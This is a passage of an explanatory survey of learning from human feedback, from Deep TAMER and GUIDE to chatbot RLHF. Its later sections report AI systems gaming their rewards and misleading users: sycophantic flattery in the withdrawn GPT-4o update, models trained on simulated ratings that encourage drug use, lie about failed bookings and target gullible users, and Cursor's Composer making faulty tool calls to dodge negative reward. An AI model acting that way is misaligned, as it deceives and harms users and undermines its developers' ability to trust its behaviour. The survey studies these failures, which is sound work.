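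If ρ is 0.5 or less, the trainer's early errors don't worsen this limit. If ρ is 0.8, the limit after 10,000 rounds is about 1,600 instead of 100, ignoring constants. If ρ is 1, the trainer never improves, and the average loss per round may not shrink. The setting has no sequence of states, so it doesn't cover a trainer teaching a route.

A trainer's feedback can also change for reasons the agent cannot observe. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) allows a person's responses to depend on a hidden internal state, citing evidence from neuroscience that such states affect how people perceive and act. This state could include the trainer's mood or memory of the agent's earlier mistakes.

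These results leave open what happens when the feedback changes because the agent has changed, as it does with advantages. E-COACH's proof covers exact advantages, but Shah and colleagues could not prove that Q-learning converges with them. The agent's policy and the feedback alter each other, so both have to settle together. Shah and colleagues suspect that gradually lowering the learning rate would help. In 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still lists as unresolved the relationship between how fast a training signal adapts and how stable the learner remains.

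## 2018 to 2026: neural networks trained live, and how fast they learn

Until about 2017, designers of HCRL agents mostly chose features by hand, such as column heights in Tetris or detectors for a pink ball. A neural network can find its own features in raw images. But it has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and usually needs a huge amount of data to set them. Programs that learned Atari games from the score alone needed tens of millions of video frames.

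A trainer gives far less feedback than a neural network usually needs. In one of the two studies that began this line of work, trainers gave about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes. In the other, they gave fewer than 100 in 10 to 15 minutes. A hundred choices between two keys carry at most 100 bits of information, not counting their timing, a limit that worried Turing in 1950. Designers therefore had the trainer teach only a small part of the network, and used each signal many times.

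### Deep TAMER learns to bowl

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum of features with a neural network and trained it to play the Atari game *Bowling*. The player moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can apply spin once as it rolls toward the pins. The agent received the two latest screens, 51,200 numbers in all, and chose one of four actions about 20 times a second.

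Warnell and colleagues trained most of the network before the human trainer gave any feedback. They collected screens from random play and used them to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses an image to a few numbers (here 100) and the second rebuilds the image from them. If the rebuilt image is close to the original, the 100 numbers must retain most of what was on the screen. They then fixed the first network's 76,035 weights and used it as the front end of the agent, so the trainer's feedback changed only the roughly 2,000 weights in the layers after it.

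This approach could fail in other tasks. An autoencoder keeps whatever takes up space in the image, whether or not it matters, and random play may never reach the situations a skilled agent meets. The risk is small in *Bowling*, where little changes on the screen.

The agent also stored every signal with the actions it might refer to. It updated immediately after each new signal, and every ten steps it made another update from a random sample of old signals. Trainers gave roughly one signal every 25 steps, so the agent made about five updates from stored feedback for every two from new feedback.

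Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw or spin. For Deep TAMER, Warnell and colleagues assumed that a signal was equally likely to refer to anything from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, which gives slightly more than half of the credit to actions at least two seconds old. They also tried a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested for quicker responses, which gives those actions less than 1% of the credit, and agents learned less well. But the wide window covers about 76 actions, so a +1 for a good throw also gives credit to the idle steps while the ball rolled.

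Nine people each played two games, practiced giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Nine other people used the original TAMER, whose linear model learned nothing useful from the pixels. Two standard deep learning algorithms that learned from the game's score also made no progress in 15 minutes. In published results, such algorithms reach only 35 to 70 points out of 270 even after days of training.

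### Deep COACH learns to patrol a room

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* extended COACH in a similar way. Deep COACH learned from images of a room in the video game *Minecraft*. Its designers had first trained a network to compress each image to 100 numbers, using 10,000 images from random movement, and then frozen that network. The trainable part had two layers with no more than 30 hidden units. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right.

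The agent had to find a gold block in the middle of the room in one task and walk clockwise around the edge in the other. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals, though the experimenters slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed so that trainers had time to react.

Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but its behavior changed visibly only after many signals. While patrolling, it kept stopping. Successive signals had overlapping credit windows, so praise or blame for a left turn also applied to a right turn, and the agent could get stuck alternating between them. It sometimes forgot the task and never recovered. Deep TAMER did better in Sow and Taylor's *Bowling* test, so neither method is better at everything.

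The only trainers were two of Deep COACH's designers. Early in training they gave mostly negative signals, unlike nearly all the trainers in Knox and Stone's data. This may be partly because the designers knew the algorithm, and new users might train it differently.

Because trainers may give up if they see no response, Deep COACH's designers wanted its behavior to change quickly. They used entropy regularization, which pushes the probabilities of the actions closer together at every update:

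Δθ = α[ē + β∇H(π)]

Here ē is the average update from the sampled feedback, and β sets the strength of the push. The entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), is largest when all actions are equally likely.

Deep COACH always takes the most probable action, so a small difference in probability can decide what it does. If moving forward has a probability of 0.36 and turning left 0.33, a little criticism of moving forward can make the agent turn. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.01, changing its action would take far more criticism, because punishment barely weakens an established habit in COACH. The drawback of close probabilities is that a few mistaken signals can also undo good habits.

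### Old feedback and a changing policy

Deep COACH stores sequences of up to ten steps, each ending in a feedback signal, and learns from a random sample of 16 sequences at every step. This fits poorly with COACH's interpretation of feedback as an advantage, because stored feedback goes out of date when the agent's policy changes.

Deep COACH corrects for the change by multiplying the update for each stored action by a ratio:

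π_now(s, a) / π_then(s, a)

Stored data reflect how often the agent used to take each action. If the agent is now twice as likely to take an action, the ratio doubles that action's weight, so the sample better represents current behavior.

The ratio adjusts for the change in how often the agent takes each action, but it does not update the trainer's feedback. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, the advantage of the best action was 2 − 2p, where p is the probability that the agent takes it. If p was 0.4 when the trainer gave the signal and is 0.6 now, the advantage has fallen from 1.2 to 0.8. The stored signal stays the same, and the ratio multiplies it by 1.5.

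The mismatch can also make a stored signal the opposite of what the trainer would give now. A trainer who rewards improvement may praise a mediocre action early in training and want to criticize it later, but the stored signal remains praise. The ratio is small for an action the agent has mostly abandoned, which limits the harm, but it cannot turn praise into criticism.

Two other features of Deep COACH weaken the correction. The theory behind the ratio requires the agent to choose actions at random according to its policy, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable one. Its designers acknowledge this mismatch but thought trainers could not judge an agent that behaved erratically. Entropy regularization also keeps the action probabilities close together, so most of the ratios are probably near 1 and have little effect.

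Late in the patrol task, the agent sometimes cut across the room after a few updates from stored feedback, then recovered. The designers attribute this to forgetting, a common problem in neural networks. Outdated feedback could cause the same lapses, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two causes.

Reusing old signals fits Deep TAMER's assumptions better, because Deep TAMER treats feedback as a fixed property of the state and the action. But it never discards a signal, so if a trainer's standards rise, the agent keeps learning from feedback given under the old ones.

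### Fifty trainers and a learned stand-in

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested live training of neural networks with a larger group, 50 adults who had no prior knowledge of the tasks or algorithms. Trainers rated the agent from −1 to 1 by moving a mouse over a window for ten minutes per game. The main difference from Deep TAMER is that they gave feedback continuously. At about two ratings per second, each trainer gave roughly 1,200 ratings per game, not many more than Deep TAMER's trainers gave in 15 minutes.

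The program shifted the ratings back by a fixed delay of one or two seconds, depending on the game, and added them to the game's own reward. A second network learned to predict the ratings from the images and the agent's actions. When the person stopped, this network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes.

In two of the three games, the agent moved through a maze it could only partly see, looking for treasure or chasing an opponent. GUIDE's success rate in these games was up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm's without a trainer, and GUIDE reached that algorithm's level in half the time. The 30% figure seems to come from the 15 trainers who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, but the average across all 50 trainers was also well ahead. People who were good at mentally rotating shapes and fitting them together tended to train better agents.

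The third game was a version of *Bowling* in which each roll was a single decision about where to stand and when and which way to steer, so the score directly measured how good the decision was. All the methods did about equally well, including those without a trainer. This makes it somewhat less clear why Deep TAMER succeeded in the original game, where programs learning from the score had to work out which of many small actions had knocked down the pins. Deep TAMER's four-second window made that easier, and may have helped as much as the trainers' judgment did.

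GUIDE treats ratings as reward and uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, a combination that led Knox and Stone's agents to avoid their goals. In the maze games, the programmed reward prevents this. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for succeeding, while a rating adds at most 1. The total for any step before the goal is therefore never above zero, so the agent can't gain reward by repeating a loop of steps (a positive circuit). Because GUIDE relies on this programmed reward, its success is not evidence that an agent can safely maximize a trainer's feedback alone over a long horizon.

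### Comparisons within five seconds

Using the stand-in assumes that a trainer would rate the same behavior the same way at any time, but Ji and Chen found inconsistent scores in GUIDE's recordings.

They suggest that the trainer's standards rise. Rising standards can make a model rank behavior in the wrong order. Suppose a trainer gives aimless wandering +0.3 early on, when the agent can do nothing better, but later gives wandering −0.3 and purposeful searching +0.1. If more than two-thirds of the wandering happened early, a model that averages the scores will rate wandering above searching.

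Pref-GUIDE, their 2025 method, compares only clips from the same five seconds. Each window contains ten clips, which make 45 pairs. The clip with the higher score wins, and the pair counts as a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the range. The program then fits a reward r to each clip so that:

P(A is preferred to B) = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

If r(A) is 1 higher than r(B), the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. In the example, the program never compares early wandering with late searching, but when wandering and searching occur in the same window, searching is preferred.

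A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains one such model for each of the 50 trainers. It then averages all 50 models' predictions for each pair and uses the result as the label for training a new model.

Ji and Chen tested both versions on GUIDE's recordings, without new trainers. The agents trained for a further 15 minutes in *Bowling* and 50 minutes in the maze games. The single-trainer version beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, but did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game with all 50. Voting gave the best results for both groups, and in the maze games it also beat a detailed reward designed by experts.

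Voting takes more human effort, however. In each maze game, an agent trained with all 50 voters uses 500 minutes of feedback instead of ten. The amount of data does not explain the whole gain, because putting everyone's feedback into a single model worked less well than voting in these games. Voting also suits the maze games because everyone wants the agent to find the treasure. Cobot's users wanted different things, and a majority vote would have removed those differences.

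### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

An agent could save its trainer effort by asking for feedback only when it needs help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tested a rule called SPARQ on a simulated robot arm. The arm asks for feedback when its performance worsens or has stopped improving for a set number of steps. A waiting period after each request and a fixed limit on the number of requests keep it from asking too often.

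The arm had to pick up a cube. With SPARQ it succeeded every time and made half as many requests as an arm that asked at every step. But an arm that asked at random also succeeded every time and made slightly fewer requests, using 12.6% of the budget against SPARQ's 13.2%. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that the task was too simple for timing to matter. The arm that asked at every step made only 1.33 requests per success, so most attempts apparently lasted one or two steps.

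SPARQ is also quite different from HCRL. A script, not a human trainer, answered the requests, and it supplied the action to take instead of judging the arm's own choice. The rule also needs a measure of progress, which here came from the programmed reward or the distance to the cube, and an agent that learns only from a trainer has neither.

People may also give different feedback when a program prompts them for it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot moved around them. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot kept enough distance. One group could respond whenever they liked, and the program prompted the other group after every third crate.

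Among the 44 people in the analysis, the prompted group gave more feedback, averaging 9.2 responses against 5.2 in the other group. But 93% of the prompted group's feedback was positive, compared with 78% of the other group's, and unprompted feedback matched much more closely how safe people said they had felt. The prompts came just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval, so prompts at a better time might work well. Without prompts, some people may give no feedback, and the researchers had to exclude four other people for this reason. The robot did not learn from the feedback, so the experiment measured the feedback's quality but not its effect on learning.

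### Two keys, a slider or a hint

GUIDE argues that a continuous scale conveys more information than two or three keys can. Its agents beat an improved Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in the maze games. But the two methods also differed in their horizon and in whether they used the game's reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scale.

There is little direct evidence comparing graded feedback with coarser feedback. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people compared two robot movements at a time, using either a graded scale or a coarser choice. After ten questions, the model trained on graded answers was better at predicting further answers, but those answers were also graded, which may have favored it. *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) argues for offering only two feedback options when several trainers teach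 one agent, because choosing between two takes less thought and errors are easier to correct. This is plausible for trainers with little time, but it is not an experimental result.

A finer scale is useful only if people use it consistently, which the interface can help them do. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), trainers scored each new clip beside four they had already scored, and could revise the old scores. About 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot to press a button, though only a few people took part.

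Trainers could also go beyond purely evaluative feedback and say how to improve an action, for example "more to the left". *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used such hints to guide agents that also received a programmed reward. Speeding up learning by the same amount took five times as many ordinary scores as hints in a billiards game, and almost ten times as many in a navigation task. Scripts supplied both the hints and the scores, so the experiment shows how much more information a hint contains, but not whether people can give hints as easily and accurately as scores.

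### Reactions recorded from the brain

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* distinguishes between explicit signals such as key presses, implicit signals such as facial expressions and tone of voice, and signals in the body. One bodily signal is the error-related potential, a characteristic dip and peak in voltage that a person's brain produces within about half a second of seeing a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it, so in principle an agent could learn from it without the trainer having to do anything.

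Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used recordings from 12 people to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. A network estimated the probability p that a person had perceived an error, and the program added a bonus to the programmed reward:

total reward = programmed reward + α(0.5 − p)

With the programmed reward alone, the arm succeeded 22% of the time. It succeeded 37% of the time at α = 0.3, but only 14% at α = 0.5. The standard deviations were between 32 and 45 percentage points, so the differences are uncertain. Kim and colleagues suspect that a large weight amplified noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious. A positive circuit might also explain the drop, because the arm earns a bonus whenever p is below 0.5 and could keep collecting it by moving harmlessly without finishing the task.

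A more basic problem is that the 12 people never saw this arm. Their recordings came from an earlier experiment with another robot. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a thesis using the same data, confirms that the program replayed them. Kim and colleagues describe feeding the recordings to the network in sequence, but do not explain how they matched recorded reactions to what the simulated arm had just done. If the reactions didn't match, the signal carried no information about the arm's behavior. The work is therefore weak evidence that an agent could learn from live brain signals.

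### How fast the agents learned

| Method | Task | Trainers | Minutes of feedback | Signals | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | Atari *Bowling* | 9 people | 15 | About 1,000 | Original TAMER; learning from the score | Beat both, and 6 of the 9 trainers |
| Deep COACH | Two *Minecraft* tasks | 2 of its designers | 10 to 15 | Under 100 | Deep TAMER; COACH | Learned both tasks; Deep TAMER learned one |
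| GUIDE | Two maze games | 50 people | 10 | About 1,200 | Same algorithm without a trainer | Success rate up to 30% higher |
| Pref-GUIDE Voting | Same maze games | Same 50, recorded | 500 in total | About 60,000 in total | GUIDE; expert-designed reward | Beat both |
| Brain signals | Simulated arm | 12 people, recorded earlier | None live | Continuous | Programmed reward alone | 37% success against 22% |
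| SPARQ | Simulated cube picking | Script | None | 0.66 requests per success | Asking at random | 100% success for both |
| CueLearner | Billiards; simulated navigation | Scripts | None | 350 to 1,000 hints | Scores | Same gain with a fifth to a tenth of the labels |

With live trainers, neural networks learned simple tasks from images in 10 to 15 minutes. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained learned each behavior in under two minutes, but it relied on features that someone first had to design by hand. Pretraining replaces that design work with computation. The times in the table exclude this computation, Deep TAMER's practice sessions, and what the Deep COACH paper describes as prolonged tuning of the algorithm's settings.

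The number of feedback signals is no better as a measure of learning speed. Deep COACH needed a tenth as many as Deep TAMER, but it was tested on different tasks, in slow motion and with expert trainers. GUIDE and the methods below it in the table combined feedback with a programmed reward, so their results show how much feedback adds to that reward, not how fast an agent learns from feedback alone.

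Scripts replaced human trainers throughout the SPARQ experiment and in most tests of CueLearner, although Schiavi and colleagues also used human feedback to train a navigation policy that they ran on a real four-legged robot. Scripted feedback is immediate, consistent and unaffected by fatigue. Scripted tests therefore don't show how well a method works when feedback is late, inconsistent or missing, or whether people would change their feedback in response to the agent.

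Simulated raters are often scripts that calculate ratings from the programmed reward, so a method can look successful by recovering that reward. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded clips of simulated agents. Unlike the simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar rewards. Some of that variation is presumably error, and some reflects preferences that the programmed reward leaves out.

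Studies with real people are often small. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 robot studies from 2020 to 2025 that used human participants, and counted ten as pilots with fewer than 25 people. The larger studies did not recruit the kinds of people who would work with the robots.

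## 2017 to 2026: from a live trainer to the ratings of chatbot users

Live training suits only tasks that an agent can learn in minutes, because someone has to watch the whole time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to teach tasks that take an agent thousands of hours of practice. They had people judge short recordings of the agent, and used a model of those judgments to reward the agent while it practiced alone.

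### Comparing short clips

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent practices, using a standard algorithm to maximize the reward that a neural network predicts. In the second, the program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from this practice, and a person marks one clip as better, calls them equal or declines to choose. The third process adjusts the network to fit these choices. The network scores every step, and a formula of the kind Pref-GUIDE later used predicts the person's choice from the total score of each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

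The trainer's reaction time no longer matters, because each choice refers to two known clips, and the trainer doesn't have to watch continuously. The program still has to work out which steps made one clip better. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per choice, and the clips they judged covered less than 1% of the agent's steps. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents that received the programmed reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also trained a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 of their own comparisons, which took them less than an hour.

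Learning from comparisons takes much more practice. Deep TAMER learned to bowl in 15 minutes of play, whereas an Atari agent trained on comparisons practiced for about a day on a rented computer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing cost about $25 and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

A person's judgment is still the objective, but the agent now maximizes a model of that judgment, and the model can be wrong about behavior nobody has compared. In one test, a script answered all the comparisons at the start of training. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points in *Pong* but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behavior changes.

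They also hid the end of each attempt from the agent, because ending an attempt when a robot falls over would reveal that falling is bad. This made the task a continuing one from the agent's perspective, which was Knox and Stone's remedy for positive circuits.

### Is the learned score a reward?

The formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. In the corridor, where the programmed reward is −1 per step, suppose one clip shows two steps toward the door and the other shows two steps away from it, and neither reaches the door. Both clips earn −2, so the formula predicts an even split, but almost anyone who knew the goal would choose the first.

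Each step forward has an advantage of 0 relative to the best policy, and each step back has an advantage of −2. If people compare total advantages, here 0 and −4, the same formula gives the first clip a 98% chance. The network would then be learning advantages, even though its designers call them rewards. These advantages do not depend on the agent's current policy, as those in COACH do, so praise for a good action would not fade as the agent improved.

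If an agent adds up the learned scores as rewards, errors in the scores can make it avoid ending a task or end it too soon. Knox and colleagues compared this method with picking the highest score at each step, and the two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, they could predict the better method from whether any loop had a positive total score and whether the best policy ended the task.

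They generated the comparisons in these runs from their own theory of how people judge, so the runs show what follows if the theory is right. Their evidence that it describes people better comes from an earlier study with human comparisons. The theory also fits a 2017 result from a racing game, in which people tended to favor any progress toward passing other cars. Agents trained on their choices outscored agents trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own reward.

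### A whole answer as one action

Developers of language models adopted the method to make chatbots more helpful. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe the usual three stages. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and then learns from examples of good answers. In the third stage, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers from their choices, and the language model is adjusted to increase:

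average score − β × (how far the model has moved from its second-stage version)

The penalty, weighted by β, keeps the model from learning to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Knox and colleagues list ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 among the models trained this way.

A conversation has many turns, and what the user writes next depends on the last answer. These developers nevertheless treated each answer as a single action and ignored the score of anything that followed, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, as TAMER does. (The model produces an answer piece by piece, but the score arrives only at the end.)

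Knox and colleagues point out that the developers did not explain this choice. It is hard to defend if the scores are rewards, since later turns matter too, but correct if they are advantages, because the rater has already taken later turns into account. The program is the same in both cases. As with TAMER, the result depends on the rater's foresight. An answer that pleases now but causes trouble later gets full credit if the rater does not foresee the trouble.

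### Training on single labels

A comparison requires two answers to the same question, but a chatbot user usually sees one answer and may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO to learn from such labels. (The name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses.) For each labeled answer, the algorithm calculates how much more likely the model is to give it than the starting model was:

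r = log(probability now / probability at the start)

Training then increases σ(β(r − z₀)) for answers labeled good and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for answers labeled bad. The function σ is S-shaped, with values between 0 and 1, and z₀ is the average of r over the model's current answers. This makes good answers more likely relative to the model's usual output, and bad ones less likely. Once an answer's r is far above or below z₀, more labels of the same kind have little effect.

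The baseline z₀ reflects an assumption that people judge an answer against all the other answers the model might have given. This resembles MacGlashan and colleagues' view of feedback, except that KTO does not include the assumption that a label will change as the model improves.

Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one answer labeled good and one labeled bad, and trained models with 1 billion to 30 billion adjustable weights. KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from the intact pairs. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer examples of good answers, which is useful because users don't give the two labels equally often. Even a simple method that used rewards of +1 and −1 did as well as DPO on all but the largest model.

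These results show that users' ratings can be used as training data, but not that a user who clicks a thumbs-up is judging what the developer wants to improve.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

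OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written principles, and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of users and how recent its data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings had probably amplified the problem. Memory had made it worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

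Some expert testers had reported before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

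The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used to train the model. As with Cobot, the designers were partly checking the model against its own learning objective.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That explanation fits what users can judge. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down is fairly good evidence that something went wrong. But when a chatbot has just told someone that their angry plan is a good one, their thumbs-up is weak evidence that the plan is good. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. The company added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's behavior could block a release.

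### Hearts and goodbyes

A similar signal came from users of Meta's chatbot, who could attach a heart to a message and did so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million real prompts each.

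| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This looks like a mistake in credit assignment. A user may have been thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the training data credited only the last message.

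The training data also counted every message without a heart as a 0. This treated silence as mild disapproval, though nearly all of it must have come from people who didn't use the button. As a result, the model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely reward. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

The 28% increase took the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot also became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The training changed the chatbot's tone for everyone, although the people who give hearts in such conversations are a small and unusual group of trainers.

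### When only a few users reward harmful answers

Cobot had a separate learner for each user, but a single language model can also learn to treat people differently, because it can pick up clues about who is writing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible consequences in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model with KTO on the best- and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process. There were four settings:

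- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit and gave high ratings when they got it.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed, but users could not see the error and gave low ratings when they heard about it.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure about doing something harmful and gave higher ratings later if they had done it and enjoyed it.
- In political discussions, users liked answers that agreed with them.

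Before training, the model behaved well apart from some bad advice in the third setting and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behavior increased in all four settings within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the risks when giving advice. The same happened with larger models from another family.

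In these tests, every user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did. The descriptions of this 2% suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate answers. It also learned to target them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so any reliable clue may be enough for a model to single out such users.

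Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent it, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model began discouraging users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the trip.

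Most of these conversations lasted only one or two turns. Short horizons kept Knox and Stone's agents out of positive circuits, but they don't stop a chatbot from learning to give a harmful answer when the very next rating rewards it.

All the users were simulated, and their instructions made them reward harm, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic. Even so, the results show that users who reward harm can affect what a model learns when they are a very small minority.

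### Learning from what users do

An agent can also learn from whether people use its work. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, trains a model called Tab that suggests the next edit to a piece of code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

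0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Making a suggestion therefore benefits the model only if p is above 25%. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

Programmers don't have to teach the model deliberately. They accept a suggestion because they want the code, though an accepted edit may still contain a mistake. Every suggestion gets a response, so the designers don't have to guess what silence means. Cursor also released a new version and collected fresh responses every 1.5 to 2 hours, which avoids Deep COACH's problem of learning from feedback on outdated behavior.

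Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In a comparative test with real users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

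Composer also exploited gaps in its reward. The designers had been discarding cases in which the agent used a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make a faulty tool call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. When feedback is likely to be negative, an agent does better by avoiding it, just as an agent whose trainer only punishes does better by ending the task. The designers later fixed both problems.

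They argue that such tricks are easier to spot with real users, who complain when their work doesn't get done. That is reasonable for code that fails to run, but relying on complaints would not have helped the customers in Williams and colleagues' booking service, who couldn't see that anything had gone wrong.

### Learning from what users write

Users reveal more in their replies than in their ratings. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the users' messages in a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% repeated a request with feedback or clarification, and only 1.25% expressed praise. Nearly all of Knox and Stone's trainers had praised more than they punished, but they were trying to teach, while people who just want an answer mostly comment when they haven't got it.

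Chatbot users often change the subject after getting an answer. *WildReward* (2026) found that about 86% of the replies that were neither positive nor negative were unrelated new requests. Such a request might mean that the last answer was fine or that the user had given up on it.

Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer a user had criticized, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. Average accuracy on four sets of reasoning problems rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that test, simulated users pointed out where a solution went wrong, giving more precise feedback than most real complaints do.

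Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only one word. The program shows the model this objection and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each part of its answer. Each part then gets a score:

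A = log(probability given the reply / probability without it)

The extra words become less likely, so their scores are negative and training discourages them. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the score an advantage. It compares what the model did with what the model would have done had it known the user's reaction. If the user's reply is about something else, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing, so the designers don't need a separate rule for such replies.

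An 8-billion-weight model was trained on an existing set of 14,000 real conversations, selected because they contained feedback. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate on a general test of answer quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and performance on hard problems fell slightly. Older models had written the answers in these conversations, so the experiment did not test whether a deployed model can learn from its own users.

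The method assumes that the user's reaction is a good guide to what the answer should have been. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to push the model toward unsafe behavior. Online shops can partly check shoppers' reactions against what they buy. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines purchases with the instructions shoppers give during a conversation and reports better recommendations on real shopping data.

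### When polite users thank an agent for failing

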